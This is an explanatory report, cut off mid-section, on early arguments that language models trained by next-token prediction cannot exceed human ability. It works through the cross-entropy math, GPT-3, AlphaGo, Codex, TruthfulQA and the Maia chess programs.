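# Early claims that text prediction caps AI at human level, 2020–2022

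## Next-token prediction and why it suggested a ceiling

The imitation ceiling is the claim that a model trained to predict human text cannot become more capable than humans. It became a matter of dispute after OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 is a language model, which means it takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. OpenAI trained it on that task alone, and it could translate, answer trivia questions and do three-digit arithmetic. Some readers expected a much larger model of the same kind to match human intelligence and then pass it. Others answered that a program that has only learned to continue human writing will, at best, write like a human.

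That answer sounds like common sense. The short piece of mathematics that seems to prove it is correct, but getting from the mathematics to a limit on ability takes further steps, and people who agreed on the conclusion took different ones.

### GPT-3 and its training

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that this was ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model (roughly, one that uses all its parameters on every input). Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in response to GPT-3's announcement, noted that it came with no blog post and drew hardly any interest from researchers. He was struck that a model with "merely next-word prediction training" could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input.

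The training text came from five collections. A token, in what follows, is a word or a piece of one.

| Source | Share of training | Passes over the source | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages, filtered) | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 (pages gathered by following links) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books2 (books from the internet) | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Books1 (likewise) | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
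| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

GPT-3 imitated a mixture of text that OpenAI had selected and weighted, although people said it imitated "the internet". OpenAI cut the Common Crawl material from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, partly by keeping pages that resembled high-quality reference texts. It also sampled more often from the sources it considered better, so Wikipedia supplied about 0.6% of the available tokens but 3% of those used in training.

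During training, the network repeatedly reads passages of up to 2,048 tokens and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens this way. Nobody labels the text as true, well written or clever, so the network's predictions are judged only against the token that came next.

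Brown and colleagues tested the model with a fill-in exercise that shows the procedure. The model has read "Alice was friends with Bob." and the text continues with "Alice went to visit her friend Bob." Each word counts as one token, as does the full stop. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Sentence so far | Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
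| (nothing yet) | Alice | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Alice | went | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Alice went | to | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Alice went to | visit | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Alice went to visit | her | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Alice went to visit her | friend | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Alice went to visit her friend | Bob | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Alice went to visit her friend Bob | . | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The loss at each step is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In the row for "went", many other verbs could have followed "Alice", so no model, however intelligent, could have reliably predicted the word. In the row for "Bob", the loss is close to zero for a model that has kept track of the previous sentence and high for one that hasn't.

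The average loss over the eight tokens is about 1.26. Its exponential, about 3.5, is the perplexity, which is in effect the number of equally likely options the model was choosing between. On the Penn Tree Bank, a test set older than the modern internet, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5. To write new text, the program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

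A base model is trained only on next-token prediction. The May 2020 version of GPT-3 was a base model. Brown and colleagues described fine-tuning, in which developers adjust the parameters further with examples of a particular task, but chose not to do it. Here, "further training" means any training after next-token prediction, whether the model learns from human ratings or from answers that a program has checked. Strictly, the imitation ceiling is a claim about base models, but people often stated it about "language models" in general, which later caused a good deal of confusion. The limitations section of the GPT-3 paper is already relevant to the distinction between base models and models with further training.

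### The formula

Fix a context, that is, everything written so far. Let *p(x)* be the share of cases in which human text goes on with the token *x*, and let *q(x)* be the probability that the model gives to *x*. If tokens turn up as often as people really write them, the model's average loss in that context is the cross-entropy:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log q(x)$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$ splits it into two parts:

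$$H(p,q) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{KL(p\,\|\,q)}$$

*H(p)* is the entropy of human text in that context. It measures how unpredictable the next token is even to someone who knows each token's exact share, and it is why some loss on "went" was unavoidable. It doesn't depend on the model, so training can't reduce it.

*KL(p‖q)*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss that comes from the model's probabilities differing from the human shares. It is never negative. For any positive number *t*, log *t* is at most *t* − 1, and so

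$$-KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;\le\; \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}-1\right) \le 0$$

where the sums run over the tokens that people do write. Equality holds only if *q* equals *p* for every token. The total loss therefore reaches its lowest possible value, *H(p)*, exactly when the model's distribution is the distribution of human text. A model can't do better than that by being cleverer than the writers. Any departure from what they would have written, in any direction, makes the loss go up.

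Suppose that people finish the sentence "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 80% of the time and with "Sydney" the other 20% (these shares are also invented). A model that copies these proportions has a loss of 0.50, the minimum. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two cities has a loss of 0.69. A model that gives 99% to Canberra, the correct answer, does worse than both, with a loss of 0.93, because its loss is very high whenever a human writer gets the answer wrong.

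The objection is serious because the training target includes human errors at the rate people make them, and even a theoretically optimal predictor would reproduce those errors.

The forum post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* answers no, but gives a fair summary of the opposing argument. GPT-N was forum shorthand for a future, much larger model trained in the same way as GPT-3. The argument is that humans wrote the internet's text, so GPT-N could predict the text by modeling the humans who wrote it. This method would be absurdly laborious, but it would work, and it would require no more intelligence or knowledge than humans have. A human-level model could therefore reach the lowest possible loss, so the argument concludes that training would not produce anything beyond human level.

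### Where the proof stops

The formula specifies a distribution over text, so it can't establish a ceiling on ability without several further assumptions.

The distribution *p* is different in every context. Training lowers the average cross-entropy over all the passages in the training mixture, and to match human text a model must match it separately after the opening of a physics paper and after the opening of a teenager's blog. There is therefore no single "human level" in *p* for the model to converge on. Changing what a model predicts by changing the text it has to continue is called conditioning, and the GPT-3 paper itself showed its effects. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 was right 76.2% of the time when given the passage alone, 72.5% when one solved example came first, and 86.4% when several did. The parameters and the training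 loss were the same in all three cases. Brown and colleagues attribute the gain to the format, because a passage on its own doesn't indicate that the answer must be exactly one word and the last one, so the model spreads probability over other valid continuations. (A fair amount of LAMBADA had leaked into the training data, but they found that this made a negligible difference.) A model may thus have a latent ability, meaning one that its ordinary output doesn't show, and the loss alone doesn't measure how much latent ability it has.

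A model's accuracy also depends on how its answers are chosen. In the Canberra example, a program that samples from the perfect imitator's probabilities gives the wrong capital one time in five, as people do. If the program always takes the most probable token, it is right every time, which is better than the population the model learned from, even though the model is unchanged and still at the minimum of the loss. This works only where most writers are right. If 80% of them had put Sydney, the same rule would have produced the wrong answer every time. So a perfect imitator can be better or worse than a typical human, depending on the question and on how the answer is chosen.

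The average loss weights each context by how often it occurs in human text, so a context that never occurs has zero weight. The equation *q = p* is meaningless for such a context, since there are no human continuations to match. These contexts are common in practice, because almost any passage of a few hundred words is unique. A useful model therefore works mostly on text that wasn't in its training data, and what it does there depends on how it generalises from the text that was. The formula doesn't specify how the model will generalise, so it neither guarantees nor rules out superhuman performance.

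The minimum describes a perfect predictor, and no human is one. Writing a sentence is a different task from predicting someone else's, and *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, a direct comparison, suggests that people are not especially good at predicting. A system that reached *q = p* across the whole internet would do something no living person can do, even if each sentence it produced looked ordinary.

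These gaps show that "it only learns to reproduce human writing" needs a second premise before it implies a ceiling. They don't show that models will surpass humans. Real training, with a finite network and finite data, stops somewhere above the minimum loss, and the derivation doesn't establish how far above or which abilities a model gains as its loss falls. The mathematics was also consistent with the skeptical view that GPT-3's successors would stall well short of human writers.

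### Three claims under one name

Between 2020 and 2022 people supplied at least three such premises, often within a single comment thread.

In the average-author version of the argument, a perfect predictor writes like a typical internet user. That would put the ceiling far below the best human work, because the web has much more mediocre text than brilliant text.

According to the skill version of the claim, a model cannot be more competent than the people whose writing it learned from. It could match the best of them, but training it to predict text would not make it any better, because no text shows a better performance than theirs.

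In the knowledge version of the argument, a model cannot know or discover anything that no human has written down, because it can draw only on existing text, however quick and fluent it is.

In terms of the formula, the average-author version treats *p* as one blended voice, ignoring how it varies with context. The skill version allows for this variation but takes the best contexts as the limit. The knowledge version concerns strings to which *p* gives little or no probability. Evidence against one version may not refute the others. A base model that writes a competent legal brief refutes only the average-author version. One that plays chess better than every player in its training data would refute the skill version, but someone could still maintain that it will never come up with a new theorem. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* discusses both knowledge and skill and distinguishes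 between them, which most contributions did not do.

### The precedent from Go

People who worried about a ceiling could point to the well-known case of AlphaGo, a program by Google's research company DeepMind that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, in March 2016. According to *AlphaGo*, Google's account of the project, DeepMind first trained the program's neural networks on 30 million moves from games by human experts until they could predict the human move 57% of the time, against a previous record of 44%. This is next-token prediction with moves in place of words. But the aim was to beat the best players, "not just mimic them", so DeepMind then had the networks play thousands of games against each other and adjusted them by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program learns from the outcome. The research paper, *Mastering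 the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), describes the same two stages.

In October 2017 DeepMind dropped the imitation stage with AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of playing itself it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was stronger than AlphaGo Master, a later version that had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie. They attributed the gain to the method being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". In a commentary that *Nature* printed alongside the research paper, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh similarly wrote that systems based on reinforcement learning can "perform much better than those that rely on human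 expertise". Anyone who applied this reasoning to text in 2020 would have expected a model trained only on human writing to hit the same limit.

Another measurement in the AlphaGo Zero paper shows more clearly than the match score that playing Go well and imitating Go players are separate skills. *A ceiling for human expertise*, a short commentary on the paper, discusses a graph of how often the network's preferred move matched the one a human professional had played. The figure never rose much above 50%, while the original AlphaGo network had reached 57% on its own set of human games. The two sets of games may well differ, so the seven-point gap doesn't mean much by itself. Still, AlphaGo Zero was a much stronger player but no better at predicting human moves, and it seems to have been somewhat worse.

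DeepMind changed several things at once in AlphaGo Zero, so the 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of human data. AlphaGo Zero had one network where its predecessors had two, took only the stones on the board as input, and dropped the fast random playouts that earlier programs used to judge a position. Silver and Hassabis credit the change of algorithm with most of the improvement, but the match doesn't show how much each change contributed. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol and Master also started from human games, which evidently did not keep either at human level once they were trained further, so the Go results are evidence only about systems whose training ends with imitation.

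AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its network was still trained to predict moves. In each round, the program played games against itself, using the network together with a search through possible continuations. It then trained the network to predict the moves and the eventual winner, and used the improved network in the next round. The cross-entropy argument therefore applied in full, because within a round the network could do no better than match its target. But the target moves came from the network combined with search, which played slightly better than the network alone, so the ceiling rose with each round.

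That trick is easy in Go because the rules determine who has won and a program can check the result instantly. Most writing can't be checked this way. In May 2020 it was an open question whether text had any comparable check, and whether a text predictor would need one.

### Statements in order of date

- May 2020: *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*
- May 2020: *The Scaling Hypothesis*
- August 2022: *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*
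- October 2022: *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*

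## The average-author version: a perfect predictor writes like a typical internet user

The plainest statement of the average-author version is a short post on LessWrong, a discussion forum for rationality and AI, by a user called frontier64, who couldn't see how superhuman intelligence would come out of GPT-3. Frontier64 argued that because the network is trained to predict the next token of web text written by humans, as N goes to infinity GPT-N will become perfect at writing what "the average internet user" could write, and that this user is not especially intelligent. Suppose a web page contains the words "The simplest method to break the light speed barrier is..." The most likely continuation is probably technobabble from a science-fiction story rather than a working method, so GPT-N will write technobabble.

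The post probably dates from spring 2022. Further down the thread, frontier64 discusses InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training that OpenAI announced that January, and mentions a new Google language model and a new OpenAI "artistic neural net". The last two descriptions fit PaLM and DALL-E 2, which both appeared in April 2022. Two papers from 2021, one on computer code and one on popular misconceptions, had already measured language models copying ordinary human mistakes, but the post doesn't mention them and argues only from the training objective.

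Forum commenters also described GPT-3 more mildly, as a system that produces text nobody would be surprised to find on the internet, and said that larger models produce even less surprising text. This is close to what the cross-entropy formula implies. It doesn't cap the model at a low level, because nobody would be surprised to find a good physics lecture on the internet. The cap in frontier64's version comes entirely from the word "average".

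The argument goes wrong because a perfect predictor of a mixture reproduces its variety rather than writing like the average of its members. If half the pages in a training set were in English and half in French, the predictor would start in each language half the time, and after a word or two it would nearly always stay in that language. Similarly, if it were trained on a few excellent essays and many poor ones, it would write both kinds in the same proportions. Frontier64's claim is true in that the average quality of the output would match the average of the training text, but few of the individual essays need to be average.

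The light-speed example has two further problems. First, its opening words suggest a science fiction writer, not the average internet user, because characters in novels might announce the simplest method of breaking the light barrier and physicists rarely do. Technobabble is a good prediction for that writer. Second, nobody knows a working method, so even the best physicist alive couldn't finish the sentence correctly. GPT-N's failure would therefore be no evidence about whether it writes like an ordinary person or a brilliant one. The example illustrates the knowledge version instead. Testing the average-author version requires a question that some people can answer and most can't.

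### Changing who is being imitated

One commenter in the thread agreed that the average internet user isn't smart, but argued that "you can set up the context such that GPT-3 expects something smart". GPT-3 already showed this. When a user carelessly set up a conversation between a human and an AI, GPT-3 was quite dumb in the AI's role, presumably because most conversations with AI assistants in its training data are dumb. When the user put a few intelligent answers from the AI into the context, the continuations became much smarter. The commenter suggested that one could at least set up a conversation between two of the smartest people in the world.

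(Another commenter just asked whether frontier64 had seen InstructGPT, which is a question about further training. The thread also turned to whether a perfect predictor might be nothing more than a human internet poster.)

The commenter reported an impression and gave no measurements. Brown and colleagues had measured gains from putting solved examples in the context, on LAMBADA for instance, but they attributed that gain to the model picking up the format of the answer, which is different from switching to a more competent author. A simple calculation with invented numbers can show how much switching could help in principle.

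Suppose that 90% of the people who write about some subject are ordinary writers, who answer its questions correctly 20% of the time. The other 10% are experts, who answer correctly 90% of the time. Everyone writes equally often. A perfect imitator with no clue about who is writing, and which samples its answer from its predicted probabilities, is right with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.27$$

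So the average-author version is about right for a bare question, since an accuracy of 27% is much closer to that of the ordinary writers than to that of the experts.

Now suppose that the context *c* contains a clue, and that an expert is *r* times likelier than an ordinary writer to have produced it. Before the clue, the odds that an expert is writing are 1 to 9. Bayes' theorem multiplies those odds by *r*, which gives

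$$P(\text{expert}\mid c)=\frac{r}{r+9}, \qquad P(\text{right}\mid c)=0.2+0.7\cdot\frac{r}{r+9}$$

With *r* = 20, the probability that an expert is writing rises from 10% to 69%, and the accuracy rises from 27% to about 68%. Two correct answers ahead of the question are enough to make *r* slightly more than 20, because an expert answers two questions in a row correctly with probability 0.81 and an ordinary writer with probability 0.04.

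| What comes before the question | *r* | Probability that an expert is writing | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10% | 27% |
| One correct answer | 4.5 | 33% | 43% |
| Two correct answers | 20.25 | 69% | 68% |
| Four correct answers | 410 | 98% | 88% |
| One wrong answer | 0.125 | 1% | 21% |
| Two correct answers and one wrong one | 2.53 | 22% | 35% |

Within each group, the table treats a writer's answers as independent of each other. Real answers are correlated even within a group, so later answers would give less evidence about the writer's group than the table shows.

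The model needn't do this calculation explicitly, but training pushes it to behave as if it did. In this imaginary population, people who have just given two correct answers give a third one 68% of the time. A model that ignored those two answers and kept predicting 27% would incur an extra loss of about 0.37 on the third, counting only whether the answer is right or wrong. A model that always wrote like the average author would therefore not be the perfect predictor that frontier64's argument was about.

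Under this reply, the cap rises only from the average author to the best one. In the same formula, the chance of a correct answer is a weighted average of 20% and 90%, so no context can raise it above 90%. By this argument, even the conversation between the two smartest people in the world would be only as good as those two people.

The cap at the average writer's accuracy holds for a program that samples its answers. A program that always gives the most probable answer can do better or worse, depending on whether writers tend to make the same mistake. Asked for the capital of Australia, it will always be right if Canberra is the writers' most common answer, and always wrong if Sydney is.

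The thread didn't discuss who would supply the intelligent lines. A user who wants help with a problem beyond their ability may not be able to write two correct answers to similar problems, and one mistake among them lowers the accuracy in the table from 68% to 35%. Other signs of quality, such as a textbook's layout or a respected author's name, can raise *r* without the user knowing any answers, but only to the extent that they correlate with correctness in the training text.

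### The question selects its own authors

The example so far assumes that every writer writes equally often. On most subjects they don't, and this affects how a model answers a question given without context. If each expert writes ten times as much about the subject as each ordinary writer, the experts produce a little over half of the text, and the imitator's accuracy without helpful context is 57%, about double the earlier figure. People who can't prove a theorem seldom post proofs of it, so the typical person who posts a proof is much better at mathematics than the typical internet user. The average-author version therefore puts the ceiling too low for specialised tasks, even without a better prompt.

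But if the experts write a tenth as much as everyone else, because they find the subject settled and dull, the accuracy falls to 21%. A model trained on such text would be less accurate than a randomly chosen person from the same population. Whether that happens depends on who writes about the subject, which the training objective doesn't determine.

### Codex and buggy prompts

A model that adjusts to the apparent competence of the author should make more mistakes when the context contains mistakes, even if it can do better. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, observed this in Codex, an OpenAI language model fine-tuned on Python code. The fine-tuning still trained Codex to predict what people had written, so the argument from imitation applies to it as much as to GPT-3.

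Chen and colleagues instructed Codex to write correct code and included either high-quality code or subtly buggy code in the prompt. The bugs were common human mistakes, such as an off-by-one error (counting one too many or one too few) or a single wrong character, and the buggy code often ran without an error message but gave an incorrect answer. Despite the instruction, Codex produced buggy code more often when the prompt contained bugs.

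They inferred that Codex could have written fewer bugs after buggy prompts, because it wrote fewer after clean ones. In this report's terms, that is a latent ability. They considered another explanation, that subtly broken code is so unlike the training data that the model performs badly on it, in which case Codex couldn't have done better on those prompts. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because the GitHub code in the training data includes plenty of poor code with such bugs. That seems reasonable. Their further conclusion, that Codex could distinguish users who wanted correct code from users who didn't, is weaker because it assumes that the model could easily be fine-tuned to detect the instruction.

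*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a paper on tasks where larger language models do worse, reports how this effect changed with model size. Larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code even when the prompt contained subtle bugs, but their results after clean prompts improved faster, so the gap grew. The paper classes this as unwanted imitation because buggy code in the training text is likely to be followed by more buggy code. Predicting bugs can therefore make the model a better imitator, even though the programmer wants the best code it can write.

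The growing gap counts against the average-author version. A model that wrote in a single blended voice would produce bugs at the same rate whatever came before. In the invented example, a model too crude to pick up the clues would be right 27% of the time, whether it followed two correct answers or a wrong one. A model that used the clues perfectly would be right 68% of the time after two correct answers and 21% of the time after a wrong one. The gap should therefore widen as prediction improves, as it did for Codex. The calculation doesn't explain why larger Codex models also did better on buggy prompts. Presumably they had also become better at programming in general, and over the sizes tested this outweighed their greater tendency to copy bugs.

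Later code models showed a far bigger drop, though partly for another reason. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gives results for four models, with 350 million to 6 billion parameters, on completing partly written programs. The score is the share of problems solved in a single attempt.

| What the models were given | buggy-HumanEval | buggy-FixEval |
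|---|---|---|
| A sound beginning | 41.1–54.9% | 24.1–37.8% |
| A beginning with a potential bug | 0.5–3.1% | 1.2–4.3% |
| No beginning | 3.9–9.3% | 2.9–8.6% |

A flawed beginning led to worse results than no beginning at all, and a model with 16 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. Not all of the drop is evidence that the models were imitating bad programmers, because the suspect lines remain in the program. A model that continues in good style will still fail unless it detects the problem and works around it. In one kind of failure the paper describes, the models didn't react to the potential bug, and their common completions stayed the same. A programmer can also overlook someone else's mistake without being any worse at writing new code. The Codex result is better evidence of a shift towards a less competent author, even though the effect was smaller.

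### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

Most people who write computer code know something about what they're doing. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested models on subjects where human text is less reliable. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics, that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief, such as whether cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. To do well, a model has to avoid false answers that it could have learned by imitating human text.

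TruthfulQA tested GPT-3, its predecessor GPT-2, the openly available GPT-Neo and GPT-J, and a model based on Google's T5. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans. Many of the models' false answers mimicked popular misconceptions. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models usually do better on other language tasks.

Lin and colleagues pointed out that this is to be expected if the false answers come from the training text. A small model that hasn't learned the story about knuckles can't repeat it, while a larger one that predicts the text better will have learned it. This is the strongest evidence for the average-author version from before 2022, because it shows that getting better at predicting human text can make a model worse at what a user cares about, and that adding parameters doesn't automatically fix this.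 Taking the most probable answer doesn't fix it either, since a misconception that many people share can be the most probable answer.

The average-author version explains the size trend more easily than the gap between the best model's 58% and the human score of 94%. If the people behind the human score were typical, a model that wrote like the average person should have scored near 94% too. One explanation is that the models of 2021 imitated human writing poorly. Another is that internet text about a misconception is less accurate than the people who use the internet. Someone who thinks that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis has a reason to warn others about it, while someone who doesn't think so has little reason to raise the subject. That would be the unfavourable case from the calculation above, where the people who know better write less. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which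 explanation is right, and both may be.

Lin and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which people hold false beliefs, so 58% doesn't measure how often GPT-3-era models were truthful in general. The decline in truthfulness with model size was measured on a handful of model families available in 2021, which is a narrow base for a forecast about GPT-N. Even on the average-author version, the decline should stop at some point, because a perfect imitator would repeat a misconception only as often as the text it was continuing. Truthfulness would level off at that point rather than fall towards zero.

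If context selects which kind of author a model imitates, the trend could even reverse under the right prompt. A larger model should be better at telling a careful medical review from a chain email, and so better at giving the answer the review would give. Its answers could therefore improve with size after a careful prompt but get worse after a careless one. A single truthfulness score for each model, measured with one style of prompt, would miss this. Lin and colleagues suggested that scaling up alone was a less promising way to make models truthful than fine-tuning them with an objective other than imitating web text.

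### The predicted plateau

In the average-author version, models trained like GPT-3 would improve until they wrote about as well as a typical internet user and then stop, even if developers used more text, more computing power or larger networks. Their loss could keep falling for a while as they got better at matching human spelling, slang and errors, but users would see no further gain in competence.

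frontier64 found this fairly reassuring. In a later addition to the thread, the user wrote that the news from Google and OpenAI was not too troubling if they kept using methods that "plateau at the level of human ability", and that a world with AI stuck at human-level thought for a while might be an interesting one. Another commenter answered that AI was not plateauing. By this point frontier64 had also moved from the average internet user to human ability in general, which is a much higher ceiling. The light-speed post implies that GPT-N would write no better than an ordinary person. The later remark is compatible with GPT-N writing as well as the best people do.

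Neither comment gave a date, a model size or a test score at which the plateau would appear, so a skeptic could respond to any better model by saying that the limit was still ahead. The average-author version could still be tested on existing models, because if a model has only the average author's voice, nothing in the prompt should make it reliably more competent at the same task. Codex had already contradicted this in July 2021, some nine months before the post, when it wrote code with fewer bugs after clean prompts than after buggy ones. That result doesn't rule out the weaker claim that a base model with no particular guidance writes about as well as the typical author of the kind of text it has been given. For a proof or a legal brief, that author may be much better than the average internet user.

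## The skill version: a model cannot be more competent than the people it learned from

The skill version of the claim is that a model cannot be more competent than the best author it learned from, even if the right context can make it write like that author instead of the average one. A reader raised the issue in December 2020, in a comment on a forum post by Lukas Finnveden, who had extrapolated GPT-3's test results to larger models. The reader, who said they knew very little about AI, asked how a scaled-up GPT-N could ever become more intelligent than the people whose data it was trained on.

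Finnveden compared GPT-N to an image classifier, a program that learns to sort pictures from labels people have given them. A classifier can become cheaper and more consistent than the people who label the pictures. People make uncorrelated errors, so the answer most people would pick can be systematically better than that of a random person. But he thought a classifier couldn't become vastly better than people this way.

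But he saw no reason why modelling the internet couldn't lead to latent superhuman ability, and noted that a perfect model would have to be superhuman at predicting internet text, if at nothing else. Reinforcement learning might then teach the model to use its abilities in ways that people wouldn't. He also mentioned an unlucky case in which a large enough network becomes a "mesa optimizer", roughly a system that has acquired its own goals during training, which would already lead it to use its abilities that way. The reader agreed that a model might be superhuman in some domains without showing it, and found this promising but "not very scaleable".

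The prediction "slightly better, not vastly better" conflicts with the strict skill version, which doesn't allow the model to be even slightly better. But Finnveden was comparing the model with a random person, while the skill version compares it with the best person it learned from. Whether averaging can also beat the best author depends on the kinds of mistakes the authors make.

### Scattered errors and shared ones

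Suppose a question has seven possible answers, and every author gives the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer 10% of the time. As in the Canberra example, a perfect imitator that samples its answers does only as well as its authors, while a program that always chooses the most likely answer is right every time.

These proportions would arise if everyone knew the answer but picked at random among the seven answers 70% of the time. They would then give the right answer 30% of the time from knowledge and another 10% by luck. A single author who picked at random that often would produce the same proportions.

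Now suppose that 45% of the authors share one misconception, 40% are right, and the other 15% are split equally among three other wrong answers. The misconception is now the most likely answer, so the program that always picks the most likely answer is always wrong.

A setting called the temperature covers the ground between sampling and always taking the likeliest answer. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

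$$q_T(x)=\frac{q(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y q(y)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, this leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1. For the two invented populations, the chance of a correct answer changes as follows:

| Temperature | Errors scattered over six answers | 45% share one misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
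| 0.5 | 73% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the last column, lowering the temperature helps slightly at first because it removes stray errors, but then hurts as the misconception comes to dominate the answers.

The comparison with image classifiers is inexact. A classifier normally outputs its top label, so it benefits from averaging automatically, whereas a text model normally samples its output and benefits only when someone lowers the temperature.

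The gain can be large, as the rise from 40% to 100% shows, but it is limited to the likeliest answer, which is always one that people already give fairly often. Averaging removes rare insights along with rare mistakes. If one author in a hundred sees the solution and the rest mostly agree on something else, ordinary sampling produces the solution one time in a hundred, and sampling at a very low temperature never does.

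The gain also builds up over long tasks. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, people slip at random on 2% of them, and any slip ruins the result. Only about 13% of human attempts succeed. But the most likely step is always the right one, so a program that always takes it succeeds every time. At least on work where most people get each step right most of the time, such a program would look far more capable than the people it learned from, without using any idea they lacked.

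### Maia and the committee of weak players

Commenters on the October 2022 post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* used chess as evidence on both sides. One believed that at least the weaker versions of Maia, a family of chess programs that imitate people, played much better than the players whose games they had learned from, probably mostly because random errors averaged out. Another wrote that even a good collection of human moves doesn't produce human-level chess unless the developers add something like reinforcement learning.

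*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced nine Maia networks. Each learned to predict the next human move from 12 million games on the chess site Lichess between players in one band of ratings, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Ratings rise with wins and fall with losses, and the Lichess average was then 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Each network plays the move with the highest predicted probability, without looking ahead, so Maia is an imitator run at temperature zero.

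That paper can't settle the commenter's claim because it measures how often Maia matches human moves (a little over half the time near its training level), not how well it plays. Maia's developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, made the claim in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, where they wrote that every Maia plays above the level it was trained on. They explained that playing Maia 1100 is like playing a committee of 1100-rated players, who tend to average out their idiosyncratic mistakes.

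Maia's record against opponents on Lichess only partly supports "every Maia". In June 2024 Lichess rated Maia 1100 at 1459 in blitz (fast games) and 1578 in classical (slow ones), hundreds of points above its training band. Maia 1500 had a smaller lead, with a rating of 1662 in rapid games. But in April 2026 Lichess rated Maia 1900 at 1686 in blitz, more than 200 points below the players it imitates. The weakest and strongest training bands are 800 points apart, but the blitz ratings of the two bots differ by only about 230. These comparisons are rough because the formats and dates differ. The bots also get some help from prepared openings, according to CSSLab's *maia-chess*, the project's code page.

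*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which the second commenter had cited, had already described this pattern. It drew on the same Lichess ratings, so it isn't independent evidence. The weakest Maias appeared to outperform the players they imitated, but with each step up in the training data, Maia's strength rose much less than the players' did. Maia 1900 was "hundreds of Elo short" of the players it imitated (Elo is the usual unit of chess ratings). In Go, programs that only imitated the games of top experts and masters had not got past a middling expert level on various servers. So the first commenter was right about weak players and the second about strong ones.

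The committee is limited partly because its members make some of the same mistakes. Even when a player makes a mistake as bad as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. CSSLab (2020), the Toronto group behind Maia, had thought it possible that human play was a mixture of good moves and random blunders, with weaker players blundering more often, which would have made the blunders impossible to predict. In one position from the Lichess announcement, the networks predicted that players stop choosing a tempting wrong move only at a rating of about 1500. A committee of 1100-rated players would vote for that move, and lowering the temperature would make that choice more certain.

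Shared mistakes explain why Maia 1100 still blunders. They don't explain why Maia 1900 is worse than the players it learned from, since a perfect imitator of those players would by definition play as well as they do, even with plain sampling. Something must be missing from the imitation, and it is probably looking ahead. Jacob and colleagues combined the Maia networks with a small search, which tried out 50 continuations before each move. With the best setting for each network, its accuracy at predicting human moves changed like this:

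| Network and players predicted | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |

The gain is largest for the strongest players, as one would expect if they calculate further ahead and a network that answers at once can't fully reproduce the result. Some settings both predicted people better and won over 90% of games against the network alone. Maia 1900's shortfall is therefore weak evidence for an imitation ceiling. It shows a network that hasn't learned to imitate its subjects well enough, which is a different problem and may have a different cure. (A commenter on the October 2022 post made a similar point about text: people may think for a long time while writing, but the model has a relatively small, fixed amount of computation for each token.)

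### The Transcendence experiments

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the claim more directly in *Transcendence*, their word for when a model does better than the best of its sources. They trained ChessFormer, a 50-million-parameter network, to predict the next character in Lichess games written out as text. It never saw a board, and nobody told it the rules or the players' ratings. Three versions learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively.

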